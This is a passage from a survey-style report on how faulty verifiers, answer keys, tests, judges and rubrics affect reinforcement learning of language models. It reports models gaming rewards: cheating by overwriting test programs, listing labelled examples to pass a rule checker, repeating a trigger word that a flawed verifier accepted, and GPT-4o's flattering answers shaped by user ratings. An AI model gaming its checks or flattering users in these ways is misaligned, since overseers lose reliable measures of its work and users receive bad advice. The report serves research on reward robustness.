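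A verifier flaw can affect models differently, so auditing the verifier alone isn't enough to predict the results. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that error never occurred. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, this model collapsed at most of the tolerances tested, while the base models only plateaued. The researchers suggest that the model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding close answers did little to improve it.

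### Occasional use of a trusted verifier

Developers often have a more accurate verifier that costs too much to run on every attempt. Egashira and colleagues tested whether using one occasionally would be enough. When they used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, only a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step.

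In most of these runs, the model kept writing the trigger but learned to produce correct work alongside it. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, which produced no updates, so the model learned almost entirely from the steps with the perfect verifier. Using a trusted verifier for half the steps is expensive if that verifier is a person or a very large model.

### Verifiers that nobody had corrupted

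Egashira and colleagues built their errors to be easy to find. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw a similar divergence with a verifier they had tried to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, and had a small language model, the LLM judge, recheck every answer the checker rejected. Then they fine-tuned the judge for this task. On a fixed set of answers, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

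The fine-tuned judge was better at grading than the original judge, but training with it gave a worse result. To estimate the true reward, the researchers had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, regrade the answers to 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned judge's rewards rose sharply above GPT-4o's, which fell steeply towards the end of the run. The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for training with the rule-based checker alone and 57.3% for training with the original judge.

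Many LLM judges can approve outputs that contain no real solution. When Huang and colleagues tested the original judge directly, it was also vulnerable, even though the model in training never exploited it. They suspect that the model was too weak to find the flaw, in which case a stronger one might find it. The reward from another kind of judge, which gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of the true reward throughout training.

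Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can fail in the same way. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) multiplied the step scores from one such model and used the product as the whole reward. On a set of hard problems, this reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely moved. That share also stayed near zero with the other training methods, so the results on ordinary tests are better evidence. After training on the step scores, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights solved 31.2% of GSM8K word problems, compared with 71.1% after training on an answer check. A model with 7 billion weights lost almost nothing, scoring 92.0% instead of 92.3%.

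A second process reward model that was not used in training gave further evidence that the gains were not real. It scored the trained model's solutions 0.03 on average, while the reward model used in training scored them 0.51. The researchers' own method kept the answer check and used the step scores only for groups in which every attempt had failed. With this method, the two reward models' average scores were much closer, at 0.14 and 0.20, and the smaller model solved 72.1% of the word problems.

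A checking program may make no mistakes and still check too little. Helff and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model must work out a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the proposed rule gave each example the right label, so a model could pass by listing the examples and their labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model trained with RLVR did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Helff and colleagues found no such behaviour in models without RLVR training. In their own training runs, the original checker produced the shortcut, and a stricter checker eliminated it by requiring the answer to hold for logically equivalent versions of the puzzle.

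A small amount of bad text in one stage of training can teach a model an exploit that the next stage amplifies. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. Khalifa's team first fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reward training, and their true reward collapsed. Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true reward levelled off.

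These cases suggest that accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor basis for choosing a verifier. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge process reward models by their effect on the model they train. That test takes a lot of compute because it requires a training run for each candidate, and a short run may end before the model learns to exploit a flaw. In the experiment with the fine-tuned judge, nothing looked wrong for the first 450 iterations.

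### Verifiers that get worse as models improve

A verifier's accuracy can also fall without any exploitation, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models to judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a stronger one.

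Youden's index cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, so it was at most 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.17 for the stronger one. If the verifier's errors were random and it accepted nearly all correct answers, detecting the same difference between two approaches would take about 16 times as many attempts with the stronger model.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong models may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so their wrong solutions look correct. A stronger verifier did not help much. When GPT-4o filtered the strong models' solutions, the ones it accepted were only slightly more accurate than those accepted by a verifier with 7 billion weights.

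Rule-based checkers have the opposite problem of rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that one widely used checker rejected about 8% of correct answers from two strong reasoning models, a higher share than for weaker models. Strong models solve problems with more complicated answers, which can be written in more ways.

Both studies compare different models, not one model at different points in training. Gupta and Joshi mention a process reward model that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on, but they only hypothesize that the same happens to verifiers with an answer key. They recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the outputs of the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

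### Whether structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In their view, the outcome depends on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Even systematic errors lower accuracy only gradually, or have a limited effect, if the model cannot exploit them.

The arithmetic experiments strongly support Gupta and Joshi. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen3's score by 3.4 points, while accepting every answer that contained one particular word lowered it by 85. But the rate also mattered, since the same word did almost no harm when it was rewarded half as often. Gupta and Joshi partly allow for this by saying that structure determines the kind of outcome and rate determines the size of the loss within it. In the "python" runs, though, changing only the rate changed the kind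 of outcome, from a collapse to nearly normal learning.

The thesis also explains why some studies seem to contradict each other. Researchers who found that models tolerate bad rewards had usually flipped rewards at random, while those who found serious damage had often studied errors that followed a pattern.

The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion weights. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. The choice of model matters because models differ in how readily they exploit a flaw. Khalifa and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on examples of cheating. Huang and colleagues suspect that larger models may also find flaws that small ones never do, so the existing experiments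 could understate the danger.

Gupta and Joshi also take the distinction between random and systematic errors from a single study, in which Egashira and colleagues used one arithmetic task and errors made by hand. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and none that studied the verifier's mistakes while training models on long tasks with tools.

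Theory is also less developed for these errors than for random ones, where Youden's index gives at least a first prediction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives conditions under which training raises the reward while lowering correctness. It proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the updates. This adjustment reduced hacking and increased the number of correct responses in contextual bandits, which are simple problems where a learner makes one choice and receives one reward.

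## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Researchers deliberately introduced most of the verifier errors described so far. Real training data also contain unintended errors, such as wrong answer keys, checkers that misread correct answers, and tests that miss bugs. Audits of public data keep finding such errors, which affect more than half of the examples in one widely used set of database questions. Training on answers that are actually wrong lowers accuracy by several points. In 2025, a popular model improved almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones, which for a while suggested that these errors might hardly matter, but that result depends heavily on the model and the test.

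### How often checkers reject correct answers

Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct (precision), but the checkers accept an average of only 86% to 93% of correct answers (recall). On general science questions, recall drops to between 35% and 58%, probably because there are more ways to phrase a correct answer.

One audit in the survey found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. This is a share of the rejections, not of the correct answers, so a checker with the same figure can still accept most correct answers. For example, if a checker accepts 800 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 200, of which 77 are correct, then 38.5% of its rejections are mistakes but its recall is 800/877, or 0.91.

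LLM judges accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do. In one test on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's index is therefore 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the LLM judge.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures false rejections without grading anything by hand. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as turning a fraction into a decimal or adding a full stop, so any checker that rejects a rewrite has made a mistake. The audit covered 307,420 verdicts from four checkers and scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle. Because some forms of answer are rare in existing data, Xin made up 2,000 of the reference answers. The table also gives the results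 without them.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Without the made-up answers | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 88.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 84.1% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | Spaces and punctuation |

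The two settings of Math-Verify, a popular open-source checker, disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. In the default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, the checker can reject an answer it would otherwise accept because a full stop follows it.

The second checker in the table also gave false positives that an average error rate would hide. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a tolerance of 10% stopped models from learning exact arithmetic. This checker's tolerance is a thousand times narrower, and a model has to solve most of the problem before it can benefit from it.

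Real answers contain such variants at different rates, so Xin's percentages do not estimate how often these checkers fail in training. Models can also learn to avoid the formats a checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to box their final answer because Math-Verify looks for a box. In a separate audit of groups of eight attempts, checker failures tended to occur in the same groups, possibly in part because the attempts shared a difficult question. If a checker rejects every correct attempt in a group, the attempts are wasted, but the model learns nothing false.

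Rejecting correct answers during training lowers the trained model's score modestly. In one study, a small language model rechecked every answer that a rule-based checker had rejected. This raised the trained model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points, and each training step took 6% longer. Another checker was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but training with it improved the result by only 0.8 points.

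### What tests let through

Unit tests usually err by accepting wrong programs, because they try a program on only a few inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a well-known set of Python problems, 80 times as many tests, models' scores fell by as much as 28.9%. In addition, 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong.

Even a larger set of tests can misjudge whether a program is correct. The original tests for MBPP, the set of short Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, pass 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set rejects. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. Training with the original tests raised the reward without changing accuracy on other problems, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The model had no general trick to learn, because exploiting a gap in the tests for one problem rarely helps with another.

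Tests for larger software tasks also have gaps. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs from open-source projects, and each task includes tests for checking whether a repair works. One study in the survey used an automated attacker that repeatedly tried to get a repair known to be wrong to pass the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks and on at least 25% of tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection built for training coding models. These figures measure how many tasks have gaps that a persistent attacker can find, and a model in training might find fewer.

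Writing better tests is hard. When a language model wrote tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution. A procedure that ran each proposed repair before accepting it did better, fixing 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

Even a perfect checking program can enforce the wrong requirement. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Its core program checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what the problem's author intended. An audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. The audit mechanically confirmed 398 of these findings.

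### What benchmark errors say about training data

AI companies rarely publish their training tasks, so the best-known audits concern benchmarks, the test sets researchers use to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. It examined the 138 of 500 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found faults in about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software problems.

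Mathematics benchmarks contain similar errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. In June 2026, it released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

These audits show that people trying to write reliable problems can still make many mistakes, especially when few others can check the work. They do not give an error rate for private training data. Training sets are much larger, so each task probably gets less attention, and models write some tasks. But developers can run a model on every task and discard those with suspicious results. OpenAI's sample was also bound to contain many faulty tests, because models sometimes fail a problem when its tests reject correct solutions.

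The same fault can also have different effects in a benchmark and in training. A test that rejects every correct solution lowers a model's benchmark score, however good the model is. In training, such a test only wastes the attempts at that task, unless it also accepts some wrong solutions. Published training data are therefore better evidence about training than benchmarks are, but they also contain errors. About 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a data set of human judgments on the steps of mathematical solutions, are wrong.

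### Gains from meaningless rewards

An error rate this high should do a lot of harm if a model depends on its rewards to learn what is correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on that dependence. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, was trained with five different rewards. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before this training, and the table shows how much each reward had added to that score after 300 steps.

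| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The gain from the coin toss is the most surprising, because it isn't explained by correct attempts winning the toss. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it reinforces the attempts that won and discourages those that lost. Both were correct equally often, so the two effects cancel on average. Changing the odds made little difference. The model still improved eventually when only one attempt in a thousand was rewarded, and it stayed unchanged only when none were.

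Other model families gained little from such rewards or got worse, although correct rewards still helped them. The gains also shrank on newer questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

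Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a behavior they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Nothing ran the code, and the model made up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

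Writing code does not always help. Qwen2.5-7B, a more general model from the same developer, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but did better without it. When its score rose, this was mostly because training had moved it away from code. Code reasoning therefore explains how a model can gain many points without learning any mathematics, but it does not explain how random rewards can favour one approach over another.

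### Clipping, memorised problems or a strong model

Researchers have attributed the gains from random rewards to a side effect of the algorithm, to test problems the model had already seen, or to the model's general strength.

Shao and colleagues favour an explanation based on clipping, the GRPO algorithm's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability, here 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 5% reaches this limit at 6%, but one at 90% would reach it only at 108%, so its increases are never clipped. Rewards that average out to zero can therefore still reinforce what the model already tends to write, including Python code. When the researchers removed clipping in three ways, the gains did not appear within 650 steps. However, repeated runs without clipping varied widely, and some improved by chance.

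In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) obtained nearly the opposite result with the same model. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with clipping sometimes declined. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They also calculated that the main part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because under random rewards the main part points in random directions and largely cancels out, while even a small bias from clipping can add up over hundreds of steps.

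The runs also cast doubt on the related idea that random rewards help by making the model more certain of its answers. The model's output became less varied with clipping, as this idea predicts, but accuracy could still rise without clipping, even though the output became more varied.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6%, without being given the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and Qwen answered 2% correctly.

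Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions to test whether random rewards would work on unseen problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The team concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen recall memorised answers. They argued that a strong model should have improved with random rewards on the new problems too.

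That inference is open to question because a model can be good at competition problems and poor at long arithmetic. Evaluating one of the generated expressions, whose answer is 8586.00036544592, takes careful calculation but little insight. Mao and colleagues also found gains from random rewards on newly generated word problems for some late checkpoints of OLMo-2, and memorised answers cannot account for those gains.

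Chen and colleagues think the strength of the model matters most. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with random rewards and no clipping. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the updates became too large and the score collapsed. It made similar gains with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that may also have seen the test, gained much less. On harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no real progress in 20 passes, while the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved.

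These results show that having seen the test is not enough, but it may still be necessary. Chen and colleagues note that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500. The distilled model could write at most 8,192 tokens per attempt, which is short for a reasoning model, so part of its gain may have come from learning to finish within that limit.

Their theory has a gap as well. If c attempts in a group of G are correct, they measure how much of the push towards correct attempts disappears, on average, when random rewards replace correct ones:

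average loss = c × (G − c) / G

In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 attempts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This can explain why strong models have steadier training runs. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 attempts are correct, so the formula does not generally favour strong models. It also produces no average push towards correct answers, however many attempts are correct, so it does not explain why a model would improve.

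Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Memorised problems and clipping may both contribute to the gains, by amounts that depend on the model. None of the explanations requires the random rewards to have taught the model any mathematics. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability.

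How researchers prompt the untrained model also affects the apparent gain. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same team, adding irrelevant filler text to the question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowers the model's starting score, and that much of the supposed improvement only restores what the model could do without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed several studies of this kind, argue that reward training should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

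This makes Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 a poor combination for studying reward quality. Correct rewards produce a gain of 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards, so even a large difference in reward quality may barely affect the score.

### Training on answers that are really wrong

A faulty answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time, so a coin toss is a poor model of it. The reward for wrong answers in *Spurious Rewards* is much closer. The team had the untrained model answer each question 64 times, kept the questions where its most common answer did not match the key, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. The model scored only 5 points lower than one trained on correct answers, which suggested that developers could almost ignore errors in their keys.

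Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. They then used GPT-5 Pro to find every valid answer to each problem, compared the "wrong" answers with these using a program and an LLM judge, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems.

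The rate in the first sample was more than twice the share they removed. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred such samples, so some right answers may have remained, although the final inspection of 100 examples found no errors by the judge. If some did remain, the experiment understates the harm of wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining problems. Its accuracy was lower than after training on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME and 8.5 on the AMC, another American competition. A reward that only checked whether the answer was in the required format did as well or better. These results partly agree with Shao and colleagues, since a model can still gain something from wrong answers, but they suggest that most of the gain comes from learning to put answers in the required format.

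The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that there is no safe level of error. The trend supports this, but the smallest loss could be due to chance on tests this small. The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams have 60 questions in total, so even a 10-point loss amounts to six questions.

Training on wrong answers also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. It beat the untrained model when each got one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when both got more attempts. Training on correct answers instead increased the number of problems the model could solve. The model also gave shorter answers after training on wrong ones, averaging 932 tokens on the AIME, compared with 1,343 after training on correct ones.

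Five improved versions of GRPO did not repair the damage. When half of the training answers were wrong, all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct answers. One of them was the forward correction by Cai and colleagues, which had worked on random errors. It fell short here even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

### Why a wrong key differs from random flips

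Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 20% of its attempts, makes one particular mistake in 50%, and gives various other wrong answers in the remaining 30%. The table shows the average advantage of each kind of attempt in a large group.

| Verdicts | Right answer | Common mistake | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | +2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Correct key, 40% of verdicts flipped at random | +0.32 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
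| Key contains the common mistake | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Key contains an answer the model never gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random flips only weaken the signal. If the key contains the common mistake, every update pushes the model towards that mistake and away from the right answer, so more training makes the model worse at this question. The verifier rejects all correct attempts and accepts 62.5% of the wrong ones, so Youden's index here is −0.625.

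The damage therefore depends on how often the model gives the key's wrong answer. A misprint that no attempt matches only wastes the question. A key does far more harm when it contains a mistake the model already makes. Such mistakes are likely if a similar model wrote the key, but a person can also make the same tempting error.

Such a run can look healthy. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average reward was 149% higher with wrong answers than with correct ones, partly because the experiment used wrong answers that the model already gave often. The model's output also became less varied, so it explored fewer alternatives that might have been right. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

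The example also shows why the forward correction failed. The correction applies a single error rate to all questions, but in that experiment half the questions had no errors and half had a wrong key. The correction would have had to reverse the reward on the questions with a wrong key, and nothing in the data showed which questions those were.

A wrong key is still less dangerous than the trigger words that made models collapse in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Each wrong answer belongs to one question, so the model cannot use it to earn rewards on other questions. The model also keeps learning from the correct keys. With half the keys wrong, accuracy fell by a few points, whereas flipping half of all verdicts at random leaves nothing to learn from. At low error rates, the existing experiments differ too much to show which kind of error does more harm.

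When Zhu and Kang also replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. This drop is surprising because few attempts would match such a key. The rare matches probably dominated the training. In a group of 16 attempts, a single match receives an advantage of +3.87, while most other groups have no effect because every attempt fails. The learning rate was also ten times the one that Chen and colleagues used, so each accidental match could change the weights more.

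### Correcting a real data set

Experiments with artificial errors don't show how much harm ordinary human mistakes do. Zhu and Kang studied this with BIRD, a data set for teaching models to turn plain English questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Earlier audits had found errors in more than half of it. A question can have several reasonable readings, and a query that looks right may return the wrong rows because of how the database stores its values.

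The researchers reviewed 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them (62%). One author proposed each correction, a second checked it independently, and another settled any disagreement. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion weights, on the original and corrected versions of the examples. A model's query earned the reward if it returned the same result as the reference query.

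The corrected examples improved accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points, depending on the model. The researchers measured this on a test set in which others had already corrected 161 of the 498 examples. Some of the improvement might not have shown up on the uncorrected test set, because a better model would have lost points for correct queries.

This is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiments because the errors were real and the models were much larger than the 7-billion-weight model in the other tests. But the error rate was unusually high, and each run trained the model on the same 600 examples, including the wrong queries, ten times. The loss would probably be smaller with a larger data set and fewer errors.

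The forward correction did not help here either. Models trained with it on the original examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on the corrected examples. Of the methods Zhu and Kang tried, only correcting the answers recovered the lost accuracy.

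## Tasks that have no checkable answer

Essays, medical advice and research proposals have no correct answer to look up, so developers who want to train a model on them have to reward something else, such as what people prefer, how many items on a list of criteria the work meets, or how well it agrees with the model's own most common answer. Any of these can teach the model the wrong thing even if everyone applies it correctly, and nobody can fix the problem by checking against the right answer, as they could with a wrong answer key.

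### Bad judges and bad rubrics

A specification error is a fault in the reward criteria, and a wrong verdict is a fault in how a judge applies them. If a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would still reward the wrong work, the error is in the specification. Otherwise, the judge made the error. Ambiguity is a specification error, because the request has several reasonable readings and the reward criteria don't specify which one the developers meant.

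The table applies this test to three tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response.

| Task | Wrong verdict | Specification error |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | The judge credits a counterargument that the essay never makes | The rubric asks for a thesis, three examples and a counterargument, and a dull essay has them all |
| Medical advice | The judge accepts "see a doctor if you are worried" as advice to call an ambulance | The rubric gives full credit for advice to call an ambulance at the end of a long answer |
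| Research proposal | The judge accepts an idea as new when someone has already published it | The rubric rewards a sound plan for answering a pointless question |

The test is harder to apply when a criterion is vague. If a rubric requires an essay to be "engaging", two careful readers can disagree about whether it is without either making a mistake. A developer can define the word more narrowly, but that means choosing one reader's taste over another's.

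The tasks also differ in whether better evidence exists. Medical advice affects a patient's health, but the training program receives no data on those effects. It may take years to learn whether a research proposal was worthwhile, if anyone carries it out. For an essay, readers' reactions may be the only evidence there is.

### How preferences become a reward

RLHF avoids the need to write a rubric by asking people which of two responses they prefer. To turn the choices into a reward, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) explains. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other:

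P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. If 90 choose A, the gap is about 2.2, and it is 0 if the raters split evenly.

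When 73 of 100 raters choose answer A over answer B, the split can have different causes. Suppose everyone prefers A, but 27 raters click the wrong button. The fitted scores still put A ahead, which is correct. Now suppose instead that A is concise and B is detailed, and all the raters choose the one they want. The data are identical, so the reward model is too, and the language model learns to give concise answers even to the people who want detail. Collecting more ratings of this kind would measure the split more precisely without revealing its cause. Asking the same people again would help, because careless raters, unlike those with settled tastes, would often change their answers.

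GRPO can also make a small majority among raters count as much as a large one. If a group contains only two kinds of response, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between their scores, so a 55–45 split produces the same advantages as a 95–5 split. In real groups, the responses differ in other ways too, so a small gap has less influence.

Some disagreements do not fit any set of scores. Suppose a third of raters rank three essays A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three essays the same score.

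People disagree even about narrow questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared the judgments of three leading language models with those of human experts on whether medical and scientific answers met particular criteria. The models' agreement with the experts, measured by macro-F1, was 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, about as high as agreement between human graders on two similar benchmarks. Agreement is probably lower on which of two whole answers is better, because there is more room for differences of taste.

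Methods designed for random errors in preferences may not work on errors that follow a pattern. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a study of preference-based reinforcement learning in which the errors depended on features of what the raters were comparing. In some settings, these errors seriously worsened the performance of a leading noise-robust method, and a method with no explicit correction often did better. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which the votes of nine leading language models together gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

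### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

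One of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published how it weighted the rewards, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

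| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Flattery becomes the better strategy once the ratings make up more than a third of the total. Neither signal has changed, and both may accurately measure what they record.

Users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers were of some use, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. They were also plentiful, because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Averaging over that many users largely cancels random errors, but it does not remove a general liking for agreeable answers. This was a specification error, because a thumbs-up can correctly record that someone liked an answer that was bad for them. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term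 feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. It had used the same kind of feedback in training, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the feedback was misleading. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users seemed to like it.

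The episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have contributed in combination. It published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

### Rewards from a rubric

A rubric makes the specification explicit. For each prompt, somebody writes a set of criteria with weights, and an LLM judge decides whether the response meets each one:

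reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used such rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They ran each experiment twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They also used three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as a reference panel, but not for training.

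Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The table shows how the share of wrong credits changed and how often each judge agreed with the panel on the untrained model's answers. The last column shows the change in overall quality, which leading models rated on a seven-point scale without seeing the rubric.

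| Subject and judge | Agreement with panel | New credits that were wrong | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

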